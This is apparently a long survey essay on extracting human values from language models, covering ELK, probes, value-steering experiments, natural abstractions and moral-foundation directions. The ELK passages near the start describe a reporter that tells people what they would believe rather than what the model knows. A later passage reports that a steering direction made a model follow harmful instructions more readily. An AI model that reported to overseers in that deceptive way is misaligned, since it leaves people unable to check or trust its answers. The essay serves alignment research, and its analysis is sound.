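The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, infers what a person who saw them would believe, and outputs that. When people understand what happened, both give the same answers, so both have the same training loss. If the people who label the examples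 make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't show which of the two it is either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a model that outputs whatever the questioner is most likely to believe, and so answers yes.

A value extractor has the same problem. Suppose a model's activations include two numbers for every policy, the damage it does (*d*) and the damage an ordinary judge would notice (*n*). Judges score a set of policies, and researchers train a linear probe, *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*n*, to predict the scores. In the training set the judges notice all the damage, so *d* = *n*, and a policy that does 5 units of damage gets a score of −5. The weights (−1, 0) fit perfectly, but so do (0, −1), (−0.5, −0.5) and any pair that adds up to −1.

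Leaving aside the lower bills, the water policy has a *d* of 8 and an *n* of 0, so the three probes score it −8, 0 and −4. Ten thousand more training cases like the existing ones would not show which probe is right. A case where the judges missed 3 units of damage and gave a score of 0 would be misleading, because it fits only (0, −1), the probe that ignores hidden damage.

Better data would help up to a point. If a public inquiry uncovered 5 units of unnoticed damage and the judges then scored that policy at −5, only (−1, 0) would fit. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy for the vault, in which a person operates it, tries to fool the other people watching, and labels the result herself. They object that training might then produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks for every trick a human could think of. The equivalent in the probe example is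 a third number, *m*, for the damage an inquiry would uncover. In every training case *m* equals *d*, so a probe that uses only *m* fits perfectly but misses any damage that an inquiry would miss.

AI assistants could teach people more science so that they can label more, but a network may learn some things in training far more easily than people could come to understand them, even with that help. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict best. That picture might contain no diamonds or robbers, in which case people could use it to label only the video. This is close to the pointers problem, and it would be less likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true (see "Whether a trained model forms a concept of human values").

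Since data alone doesn't distinguish between the reporters, the remaining option is to change the training to favour the translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video, then answers according to that story. A value extractor could earn the same reward by varying its verdicts at random, without becoming any more sensitive to lead in the water.

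These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and their main example assumes a predictor that reasons much more neatly than real networks do. Their arguments therefore don't show that probes on today's models usually find a simulated judge. Researchers can test whether a probe has found one by constructing cases where the model has information that the judges lacked, but only for kinds of damage that the researchers themselves know about.

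A value extractor is supposed to report human reactions as well as facts, unlike a system that only has to report whether the diamond is in the vault. It may be best to have a translator supply only the facts and a simulated judge react to them. The simulated residents would presumably reject the switch if they were told about the lead. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to narrow factual questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function. But someone would have to choose which facts the judge hears, and could easily choose badly when a plan has a million consequences.

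### Values expressed unprompted and on request

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether a model represents a value the same way when it expresses that value unprompted as when someone tells it to. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes benevolence, power, security and tradition. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite.

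Han and colleagues had models, mainly small ones such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations. In one condition, the model had no special instructions. In the other, it had a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to prioritise one of the values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers then used the difference-in-means method to compute an intrinsic vector from the first condition and a prompted vector from the second.

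For each value, the two vectors point in partly similar directions. Han and colleagues calculated the axis that the two have most in common. The ten shared axes reproduce Schwartz's circle reasonably well, at least in the arrangement of its four broad groups, but the axes for the differences between the vectors do not. Many neurons that contribute to the shared axes also respond to fairly abstract ideas. For example, some that contribute to the security axis respond to institutional risk and safety.

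To find out what each vector does by itself, the researchers removed its overlap with the other one:

*v*′ = *v* − ((*v* · *u*) / (*u* · *u*)) *u*

Here *v* is the vector they keep and *u* is the one whose direction they remove. If *v* were (3, 1) and *u* were (4, 0), *v*′ would be (0, 1). They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each version and measured how much more strongly it endorsed the value, first on Schwartz's questionnaire and then in free-form answers that GPT-4o scored. The figures are averages over the ten values and five languages:

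| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted direction | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic direction | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect and the intrinsic vector keeps 27%. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain additional information. But in free-form answers, both vectors keep about half of their effect, so the additional information may have more to do with how the model fills in a questionnaire than with the value.

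Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along their average made models follow instructions more readily, including instructions unrelated to values and some that asked for harmful content. A benevolence vector that researchers extract by telling a model to be benevolent is therefore partly a vector for following instructions. Intrinsic vectors lead to more varied wording than prompted ones, and the neurons specific to them respond to relevant situations even when the text never names the value. For achievement, these situations include working on personal projects and overcoming setbacks.

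The shared axes are the best candidates here for the model's concepts of the values, but they don't show how much people care about each value or whether the model cares about any of them. The intrinsic condition measures something like the Assistant's habits, and the prompted condition measures how the model portrays someone with a given priority. Both also depend partly on GPT-4o-mini's labels for which answers were benevolent, though Han and colleagues checked these against human labels.

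### Whether understanding was ever the hard part

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote for years that human values are complicated and that this makes alignment hard. In a story by Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. When GPT-4 had little trouble with such cases, some people argued that MIRI had been wrong. The usual answer was that MIRI had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficult part was making it care about them.

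Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this answer leaves out a step. Besides understanding values and caring about them, a system might provide an explicit function that people can use to check how good an outcome is. A system that merely understood values might not provide one, since it could lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that MIRI also expected such a function to be hard to obtain, and quotes a 2016 paper by its researcher Nate Soares: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." He says GPT-4 already distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, in text that anyone can read, but he doesn't claim that it cares about human values.

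Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, agree that the problem of specifying what people want looks different now. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Language models already contain the knowledge that a phone probably belongs to somebody. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further and says that people can now convey to a computer both what they mean and what they actually want, which they could not do ten years ago.

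Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's preferences is quite different from getting it into its predictions, and that the complexity of values matters because it makes the preferences harder to get right. Another critic said that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

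One commenter on Barnett's post objected that the ease of specifying human values matters only in comparison with other goals. A better world model makes it easier to specify kindness, but also "whatever gets a high rating", and training may produce whichever is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss training on human text in *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that it makes human-like concepts more prominent in an AI, but say this doesn't help much because the AI could end up with drives only loosely related to those concepts.

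Most of these replies concern the model's own preferences, which extraction would not fix. Barnett's point about a usable function directly concerns extraction, and it is persuasive for everyday cases. But when someone asks GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, its answer may depend on what it has learned about people's values, on what a typical author would write, or on what raters liked during training. All three give the same answer in everyday cases. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than ordinary human judgment, but that judgment fails in the case of the town's water, and it would fail more often with plans that no human could follow.

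In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models do not separate knowledge from values, and so rejects the distinction behind the dispute. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is what people write. What it has learned about plausible text therefore already includes people's values. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis (that any level of intelligence can go with any goal) doesn't apply to language models.

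The argument assumes that authors follow conventional ethics, and Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels contain many such plans. To predict a poisoner's next line, a model has to represent both that his neighbours would be horrified and that he doesn't care. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a few words of instruction changed which value a model expressed without changing anything it had learned, which also counts against the claim. Heylighen's example does show that the author average is often decent. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defends a more modest position, that the orthogonality thesis is correct in the abstract but misleading about the systems companies are building. That could be true even if a model's knowledge of values and its own preferences are separate and just usually happen to agree.

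### When people disagree

The scores for the water policy treat "people" as a single group. Leibo and colleagues object to an idea they find throughout alignment research, that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a story about religious fundamentalists who are close to completing a superintelligence and stop to imagine that an atheist was building it instead. Both sides reason that neither should impose its morality on the other. Leibo and colleagues think this treats every moral disagreement as the result of a misunderstanding or too little time to think.

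They believe that laws, courts, legislatures and shared ideas of what is appropriate hold societies together despite fundamental disagreements. They also draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that people don't experience their morality as a universal core with local additions. Violating a local custom can feel just as wrong as doing something every culture forbids. If there is a morality that everyone would accept, it must leave out much of what people care about.

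An average across authors is misleading when they disagree. Suppose half the authors score a law permitting assisted dying at 8 and the other half at −8. The average is 0, the same as for something nobody minds, such as a change in the colour of bus tickets. Averaging across contexts causes a similar problem. Leibo and colleagues point out that an assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. A single direction for "acceptable" would therefore suit neither setting very well.

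An extractor could instead produce a separate function for each group and record whose values each one represents, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each group gets. Leibo and colleagues stress that every decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and that the losers must have reasons to stay engaged in society. A utility function doesn't provide those reasons. A model trained on human text has probably also learned much about elections, courts and compromises, which people accept even when they lose, but finding that knowledge would be a different project from finding a common goal.

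Leibo and colleagues offer their view as a more useful way to think about society, but they don't prove that people's values would fail to converge. Some disagreements are misunderstandings. If half a town opposed a new water supply because they had heard it contained lead, and the other half supported it because they hadn't, telling everyone about the lead would probably end the argument. Telling everyone the same facts about assisted dying probably wouldn't settle that disagreement. A model that could predict how each group would react to the facts might help researchers distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, provided that they could separate the model's information about the facts from its predictions of what each group already believes.

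## Whether a trained model forms a concept of human values

John Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a model can predict people perfectly and still not contain their values in a usable form. He uses a simulation like one that tracks every molecule in every resident of a village. Such a simulation could predict everything the villagers say about right and wrong, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody could pick those values out from among the molecules. Extraction therefore needs a model that represents values compactly enough for researchers to find them, for example as a direction or a small set of features.

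Wentworth nevertheless expects trained networks to represent many things compactly. Some networks have a single neuron, or a direction across a few neurons, that responds to trees, although the simulated village shows that prediction doesn't require one. He explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds learning about the same world arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts.

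### Three premises

An abstraction, as the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* puts it, is a relatively short summary that captures the information relevant for prediction. Wentworth's project announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three premises about such summaries:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away.
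2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Tree" is a summary of this kind. It leaves out the position of every cell and the exact pattern of the bark, which have no predictable effect on anything a mile away, and keeps what we can learn about other trees from looking at one. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It has a huge number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

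As evidence for human-compatibility, he points to how quickly babies learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at one can soon recognise other apples. If babies had to consider every possible way of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and non-apples, they would need something like 2^1,000,000 examples, so they must already be inclined to notice the kinds of things that words refer to. This doesn't show that an AI would notice the same things, since the inclination might come from having a human brain.

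The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of whales, which some old texts describe as fish. Wentworth replied that words refer to clusters with blurred edges. A whale is at the edge of the fish cluster because of its shape and also belongs with the mammals because of its genes and metabolism. He would worry more about a word that always caused confusion because no two people had quite the same concept of it. "Fairness" may be closer to that kind of word. In Osman and d'Inverno's example of the uHelp app, the single mothers and the volunteers could have argued about fairness for some time before realising that they meant different things.

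Convergence doesn't require every mind to have every concept. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing when they first saw it. An AI might similarly lack a human concept only because its training data didn't require it.

### A box of gas and two thousand coin flips

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a closed box. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities multiplies. If each collision doubled it, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the velocity itself after about 30 collisions. Very soon the observer knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, and together they contain all the information that still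 helps to predict the gas. This holds for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the physics of the gas.

Wentworth generalises this in what he calls the telephone theorem. Information can travel a long way only if each step preserves it almost perfectly, as in the children's game of telephone. Not everything about a physical system has such a simple summary. A commenter on the 2025 update gives the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C, because the answer depends on too many interactions. Textbooks focus on what people can explain, so simple summaries may look more common than they are. The gas example also involves some human choice, since deriving temperature from the motion of molecules requires deciding which differences between their arrangements to ignore.

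Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. They take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent variable Λ, which is something people or machines infer rather than observe. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means once you know Λ, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either part alone. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where 0 is certainty and 1 is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two well-separated regions of the gas, temperature meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once you know that reading, measuring the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in the other.

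Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, gets 620 heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If you don't know the bias, you would expect about 620 heads in the second batch based on the first. But if you know that the coin comes up heads 61% of the time, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

The coin's bias satisfies redundancy approximately. The standard error of an estimate from *n* flips of a coin with bias *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 1,000 flips is at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. The first batch gives an estimate of 0.62, and if the second has 607 heads, it gives a similar estimate of 0.607. Redundancy would fail if each batch were a single flip, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

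A good natural latent often has to be slightly vague. The exact total number of heads, for example, fails mediation because knowing it makes the batches dependent on each other. If the total is 1,227 and the first batch has 620 heads, the second must have exactly 607.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell. If it has 620 heads and 380 tails, for example, the first batch almost certainly had more heads too. The answer is in doubt only if the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6% if every bias was equally likely beforehand. In those cases the remaining uncertainty is roughly one bit, so the average over all cases should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

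### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, and the two parts are independent given either set of variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the person's variable is a natural latent, it is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's variables, whatever those are. They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee.

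The first half of the proof works because anything that both batches of flips reveal must be part of what connects them. The AI's variables account for the whole connection, so they must contain it. For the second half, the AI could use the complete list of results from the first batch as its variable, since once that list is known, neither batch reveals anything further about the other. The person's variable must then be computable from the first batch alone. The AI could equally have used the second batch, so the person's variable must also be computable from that batch alone, which is the redundancy condition. Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. In the coin example, the theorem implies that knowing the true bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

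This is encouraging for extraction because the theorem doesn't assume that the AI's mind resembles a human one. But the function that turns the AI's variables into human ones could be extremely complicated. In the simulated village, honesty might be a function of the positions of molecules, and knowing that such a function exists would bring researchers no closer to finding it. The theorem also assumes that both minds divide the world into the same two parts. Wentworth thinks physics makes some divisions much more sensible than others, since things mainly affect what is near them in space and time. It is less clear how to divide up a person's moral life.

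One could divide a person's behaviour into work and home. A shopkeeper's honesty would then be a natural latent if her behaviour in either place were enough to reveal it, and if, once it was known, her behaviour in one place gave no further help in predicting her behaviour in the other. Many people don't meet these conditions. If she never overcharges a customer but regularly lies to her husband, inferring her honesty at home from her conduct in the shop would give the wrong result. The natural concept might be narrower, such as honesty about money.

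The theorem is about what a mind's variables determine, so it doesn't show that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect them. A system that can pass only limited information from one place to another will tend to pass on the smallest summary that still allows good predictions. A system that must cope with missing or misleading inputs will tend to track what many inputs reveal at once. These pressures matter because good performance alone doesn't guarantee natural latents. As Wentworth told AXRP, a network could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally, although its interior would look like noise.

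### The things people value, and values themselves

Even if the things people care about are natural concepts, "human values" may not be one. If a model represents friends, pain and promises much as people do, the pointers problem becomes easier, but a compact representation of values would also have to include how much people care about each of these things and how they trade one off against another.

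Wentworth was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. In *Alignment By Default* he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values, which sounds like a claim about values themselves. In a comment in late 2021 he said that the figure referred to the things people care about being natural abstractions, together with the hypothesis as a whole, and he raised it to at least 85%. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he still expected the natural abstraction part to "basically work", but he gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary training would then produce an aligned AI, mainly because human raters make systematic errors that a model can learn. These figures are his personal estimates.

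He argues for the stronger claim by comparing a person's values to a tree's branching pattern. The concept "human" summarises what an observer can learn about other people from one person, just as "tree" does for trees. Values are one component of the first summary, and a branching pattern is one component of the second. The comparison may support less than he intended, because an oak and a poplar branch differently. The natural concept is that a tree has some branching pattern, which an observer fills in for each tree. A model might similarly have a natural concept of "what this person values", with different contents for a monk and a gambler, but no single concept of what humans value.

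Wentworth doubts the stronger claim mainly because values differ so much between cultures. But such disagreement may support the weaker claim. Two people can argue about how much liberty to give up for safety only if they have roughly the same concepts of liberty and safety. A model that predicts both sides of the argument would need those shared concepts, as well as a representation of each side's position.

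An informal test for a natural abstraction is whether people usually understand what you mean after a few examples, without a formal definition. "Human values" seems to pass, but "evolutionary fitness" does not, since students routinely misunderstand it. However, the test can't show whether people have the same priorities in mind, because listeners may be recognising the list of things people care about and filling in their own priorities.

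### Why language might help, and what it might miss

In a 2023 account of the brain that he called speculative, Beren Millidge proposed that human values are largely verbal concepts shaped by culture. In his view, people acquire these concepts through the same kind of predictive learning that trains a language model. Parents teach their children values explicitly, and people judge each other's behaviour all the time. Concepts that come up so often in conversation should be prominent in any system that predicts what people say. Millidge doesn't expect to find a consistent moral system behind these concepts, just as there is no consistent system behind the concept of a chair. But he thinks they are highly compressible, and that larger models trained on more human data should represent them better.

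In his account, learning a value and caring about it are separate steps. The predictive part of the brain forms the concept, and a reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to it. Feelings also spread between concepts that people often encounter together. Someone who supports a party's tax policy may come to like its logically unrelated policy on fishing quotas because she keeps hearing speeches that praise both. A language model trained on those speeches would also learn to associate the two policies. Researchers who extracted the model's concept of a value might extract such associations too, and would need a way to tell which ones people would keep on reflection.

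A commenter on the 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on the architecture of a particular mind. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but much less natural for AIs. Unlike the properties of a gas in a box, how funny a joke is depends on who hears it.

This objection is weaker for language models, because human minds are part of the world they have to predict. A system trained only on videos of the planets would have no use for a concept of humour, but a model that has to predict where the word "laughter" will appear in the transcript of a comedy show needs some version of one. That version might still fail in unfamiliar cases. A person can find out whether a new kind of joke is funny by noticing whether she laughs, but a model that doesn't share the reaction can only judge by how the joke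 resembles others.

The commenter worries more about such cases because how people's values extend to new situations, as they learn more and reflect, also seems to depend on how human minds work. If so, an AI could have accurate concepts of everything people value today and still extend them in ways that people would reject. (The section "Value trajectories: representing how values change" discusses this further.) Another commenter adds that building an AI with a humanlike mind would make it more likely to have human value concepts but would not make those concepts easier to point to, and that a good outcome requires being able to point to them.

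### An unfinished theory

Wentworth and Lorell are trying to turn these ideas into a general theory of concepts. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time.

The 2025 update describes two approaches. The territory-first approach studies physical systems to find properties that make certain concepts suitable for any observer. For example, chaos makes energy a suitable concept for describing a gas. The mind-first approach trains networks of different designs on real-world data, preferably images or video, and looks for common features in how they represent it. Ideally, researchers would learn how networks store concepts in general, and could then identify a network's concepts without knowing them beforehand. This would be especially useful for values, because current methods such as probes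 need someone to label examples of the value first.

Most of the progress has been on the territory-first side. Besides the telephone theorem and natural latents, Wentworth has some methods for splitting a summary into parts, such as describing a circuit as separate wires and transistors, and for grouping similar things into clusters. But large gaps remain. Natural latents specify what information a concept contains but give little indication of the format in which a mind would represent it. They can identify the variables that belong in a high-level law but not the law itself. For a gas, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature, but not the fact that halving the volume doubles the pressure. A theory with the same limitation could identify honesty and kindness as variables without showing how people trade them off. The framework also doesn't yet cover mathematical concepts, as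 Wentworth acknowledged on AXRP.

Wentworth considers the mind-first approach much less developed. He expects it to need singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a network's structure affects what it learns. One commenter objects that the standard version of this theory describes a learner that compares every possible setting of its parameters, whereas real training improves a network by small local steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, the commenter estimates that training would take a number of steps that grows like e^(1000*c*), where *c* is some constant. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number grows only like e^(50*c*). A concept could therefore be natural, in the sense that it summarises the world well, but practically impossible for a network to learn.

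There are also doubts about the whole method. The commenter who raised love and humour compares Wentworth and Lorell to the philosophers whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to the most general principles. In this commenter's view, their framework lumps together things that linguists carefully separate, such as a particular tree and the general concept "tree". Another commenter says that they understand some extremely simple cases a little better and mistake this for being close to a complete theory. Asking for the formula for good concepts, on this view, is like asking for the formula for a strong economy. Many different ideas go into having either. (The same commenter doubts that a mind has a single place where one could write in a new goal, which "Using an extracted representation: as a goal, a check or a starting point" discusses.)

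These criticisms of the current theory are fair, since a gas and a coin are very different from loyalty or mercy. But extraction may not need a complete theory. Engineers could find a usable representation of honesty in a particular model without knowing why minds in general form that concept, though they would have less reason to expect it to work in the next model. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth warns against deciding in advance that neurons, or directions in activation space, are the units in which a network represents concepts. Researchers often do this, and when the results are messy they conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated. Wentworth thinks the mess often means that they chose the wrong units. If he is right, a failed search for a value direction would not show that the model lacks a concept of that value.

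### Whether different networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell consider convergence between minds normal, partly based on evidence from comparing networks. They cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, which proposed that capable AI systems are converging on a shared model of reality. They also cite model merging, in which engineers combine separately trained versions of a language model into one that still works. Merging is weaker evidence than it seems, because the versions usually start as copies of the same model and may have kept what they had in common.

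An older observation, which Filan mentioned on AXRP, supports the idea that networks learn natural structure more easily. An image network can memorise pictures of random dots with random labels, but this takes longer than learning to classify real photographs. However, researchers found that some image networks classified photographs more by texture than by shape. Such a network tends to label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. It had learned the same labels as people and sorted ordinary photographs in much the same way, but it had formed a different concept. Wentworth responded that the design of these networks favours repeating patterns, such as textures. Their training on still pictures may also matter, since people see things move.

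Texture and shape nearly always go together in photographs, so ordinary test pictures would not have shown which one the model used. Ordinary tests could fail in the same way to show whether a model has learned what is good or what people approve of.

Evidence about values in particular is more recent and more limited. In the 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues, the directions common to models' prompted and unprompted answers roughly reproduced the layout of Schwartz's circle, which he based on studies of people. "Value directions found inside language models" covers other work on this moral geometry. These results suggest that language models learn relationships between values that resemble the human ones. But the models' training text may have included descriptions of Schwartz's theory, and it was written by the people the theory describes.

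Agreement between language models is hard to interpret when they learned from the same text. Two models trained on the same English web pages will both associate the number 13 with bad luck, but this reflects a human superstition rather than a natural property of the number. This is partly an advantage for extraction, which aims to recover what people value, whether or not a non-human mind would recognise it. But the models could also agree because they learned the habits of the people who write most online. A stricter test would train separate models on the writing of societies that had little contact with each other, and check whether a direction for honesty or mercy found in one model could be translated into another.

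## Value directions found inside language models

Nobody has a correct account of human values to compare with what researchers find inside a language model. The main experiments therefore check whether directions in the model's activations fit a theory from psychology, either Schwartz's circle of values or Moral Foundations Theory.

### Two maps from psychology

Schwartz's original list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature). The circle comes from surveys. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that Schwartz and his colleague Bilsky used a statistical method that plots each value as a point, with values closer together if their ratings rise and fall together across people. The points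 formed a rough circle. People who rate tradition highly also tend to rate conformity highly and care less about stimulation. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts such as power against universalism as near-universal.

The evidence for the circle is broad but not exact. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites findings from 82 countries. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) reports that a refined version with 19 values, tested on 6,059 people in ten countries, "largely" showed the predicted order. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that the circle is a continuum, so researchers can choose how many values to divide it into. The circle describes only the structure of values, meaning which ones go together. The same paper distinguishes this structure from the hierarchy of values, meaning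 how important each one is to a particular person.

Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It classifies care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. A recent revision splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same share) and proportionality (whoever did more gets more).

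This theory is more contested than Schwartz's. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe a rival account in which nearly all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. On that view, someone who objects to flag-burning is imagining a victim. They also cite cross-cultural research in which the two groups of foundations do not appear in many societies, so the grouping may partly reflect the Western samples that psychologists usually study.

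### From vignettes to a direction

Yu and colleagues looked for the five foundations in seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version of it, which has had further training to answer as an assistant.

The researchers began with a published set of one-sentence moral vignettes and had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style, for a total of 1,325. In a typical care vignette, a teenager laughs at a stranger struggling with groceries. A sixth category contains behaviour that is odd but not immoral, such as wearing pyjamas to the office. When 39 people rated a sample for wrongness on a five-point scale, the new vignettes averaged 3.31 and the originals 3.45.

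The researchers ran the vignettes through each model and recorded its activation at the last token of each one. For each foundation, they used the difference-in-means method, with the vignettes about odd but harmless behaviour as the comparison, and scaled the result to a length of 1. For example, a difference of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, would become (0.6, 0.8). The harmless vignettes have the same format and also describe someone breaking a rule, so subtracting their average activation should remove whatever the two categories share.

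A direction that sorts vignettes might reflect only their style, so the researchers next tested it on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with a single moral foundation. They gave the model each post's text but not its label, then scored the post by how far the model's activation lay along the direction. If the direction represents care, posts about care should score higher than posts with no moral content.

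In every base model, posts about each moral foundation scored higher on average along that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did, but only by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority had the largest typical gap. In the median base model, a random authority post would score higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Yu and colleagues reported each gap at the layer where it was largest on these same posts, which makes the gaps look somewhat larger than they would on new posts. The foundations, which they call "highly separable", are separable on average, but anyone who used these directions to classify individual posts would make many mistakes.

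Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality has several dimensions and doesn't reduce to harm. But the harm theory also seems to predict separate directions.

A model would presumably also have separate directions for cooking, football and gardening, and separate topics can still share an underlying concern. The distances between the foundations are a better test, and they don't match the theory. The theory pairs fairness with care, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness is closer to authority. Sanctity is far from most of the others in 12 models, and loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14. Yu and colleagues say that these distances reflect how the models were trained and should not count for or against the theory as an account of people.

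### Breaking a direction into features, and steering with it

To see what a direction consists of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on four of the models. At each layer they examined, they picked the ten dictionary features closest in direction to a foundation's direction. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most, had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common, and asked five people to check the descriptions.

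In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the care direction lines up with one feature for physical suffering and another for emotional distress, as one would hope. Other features seem unrelated to the value they were filed under. One filed under authority responds to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor, and one filed under fairness responds to the grading of evidence in medical studies. The search found no feature that GPT-5.1 confidently assigned to loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the small number of documents.

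The steering test added each direction to the model's activations while it answered a moral foundations questionnaire, with a push of at most 20% of the activation's usual length. Each score was the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one rather than based on sampled answers, so a model split evenly between 3 and 4 would score 3.5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose in a nearly straight line as the push increased. The effects were modest, since on the reported slopes the full push adds about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 in the instruction-tuned version.

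The result of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds because, for each combination, the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest clean response on this same questionnaire. Small pushes to a network also often produce straight-line responses, whatever their direction.

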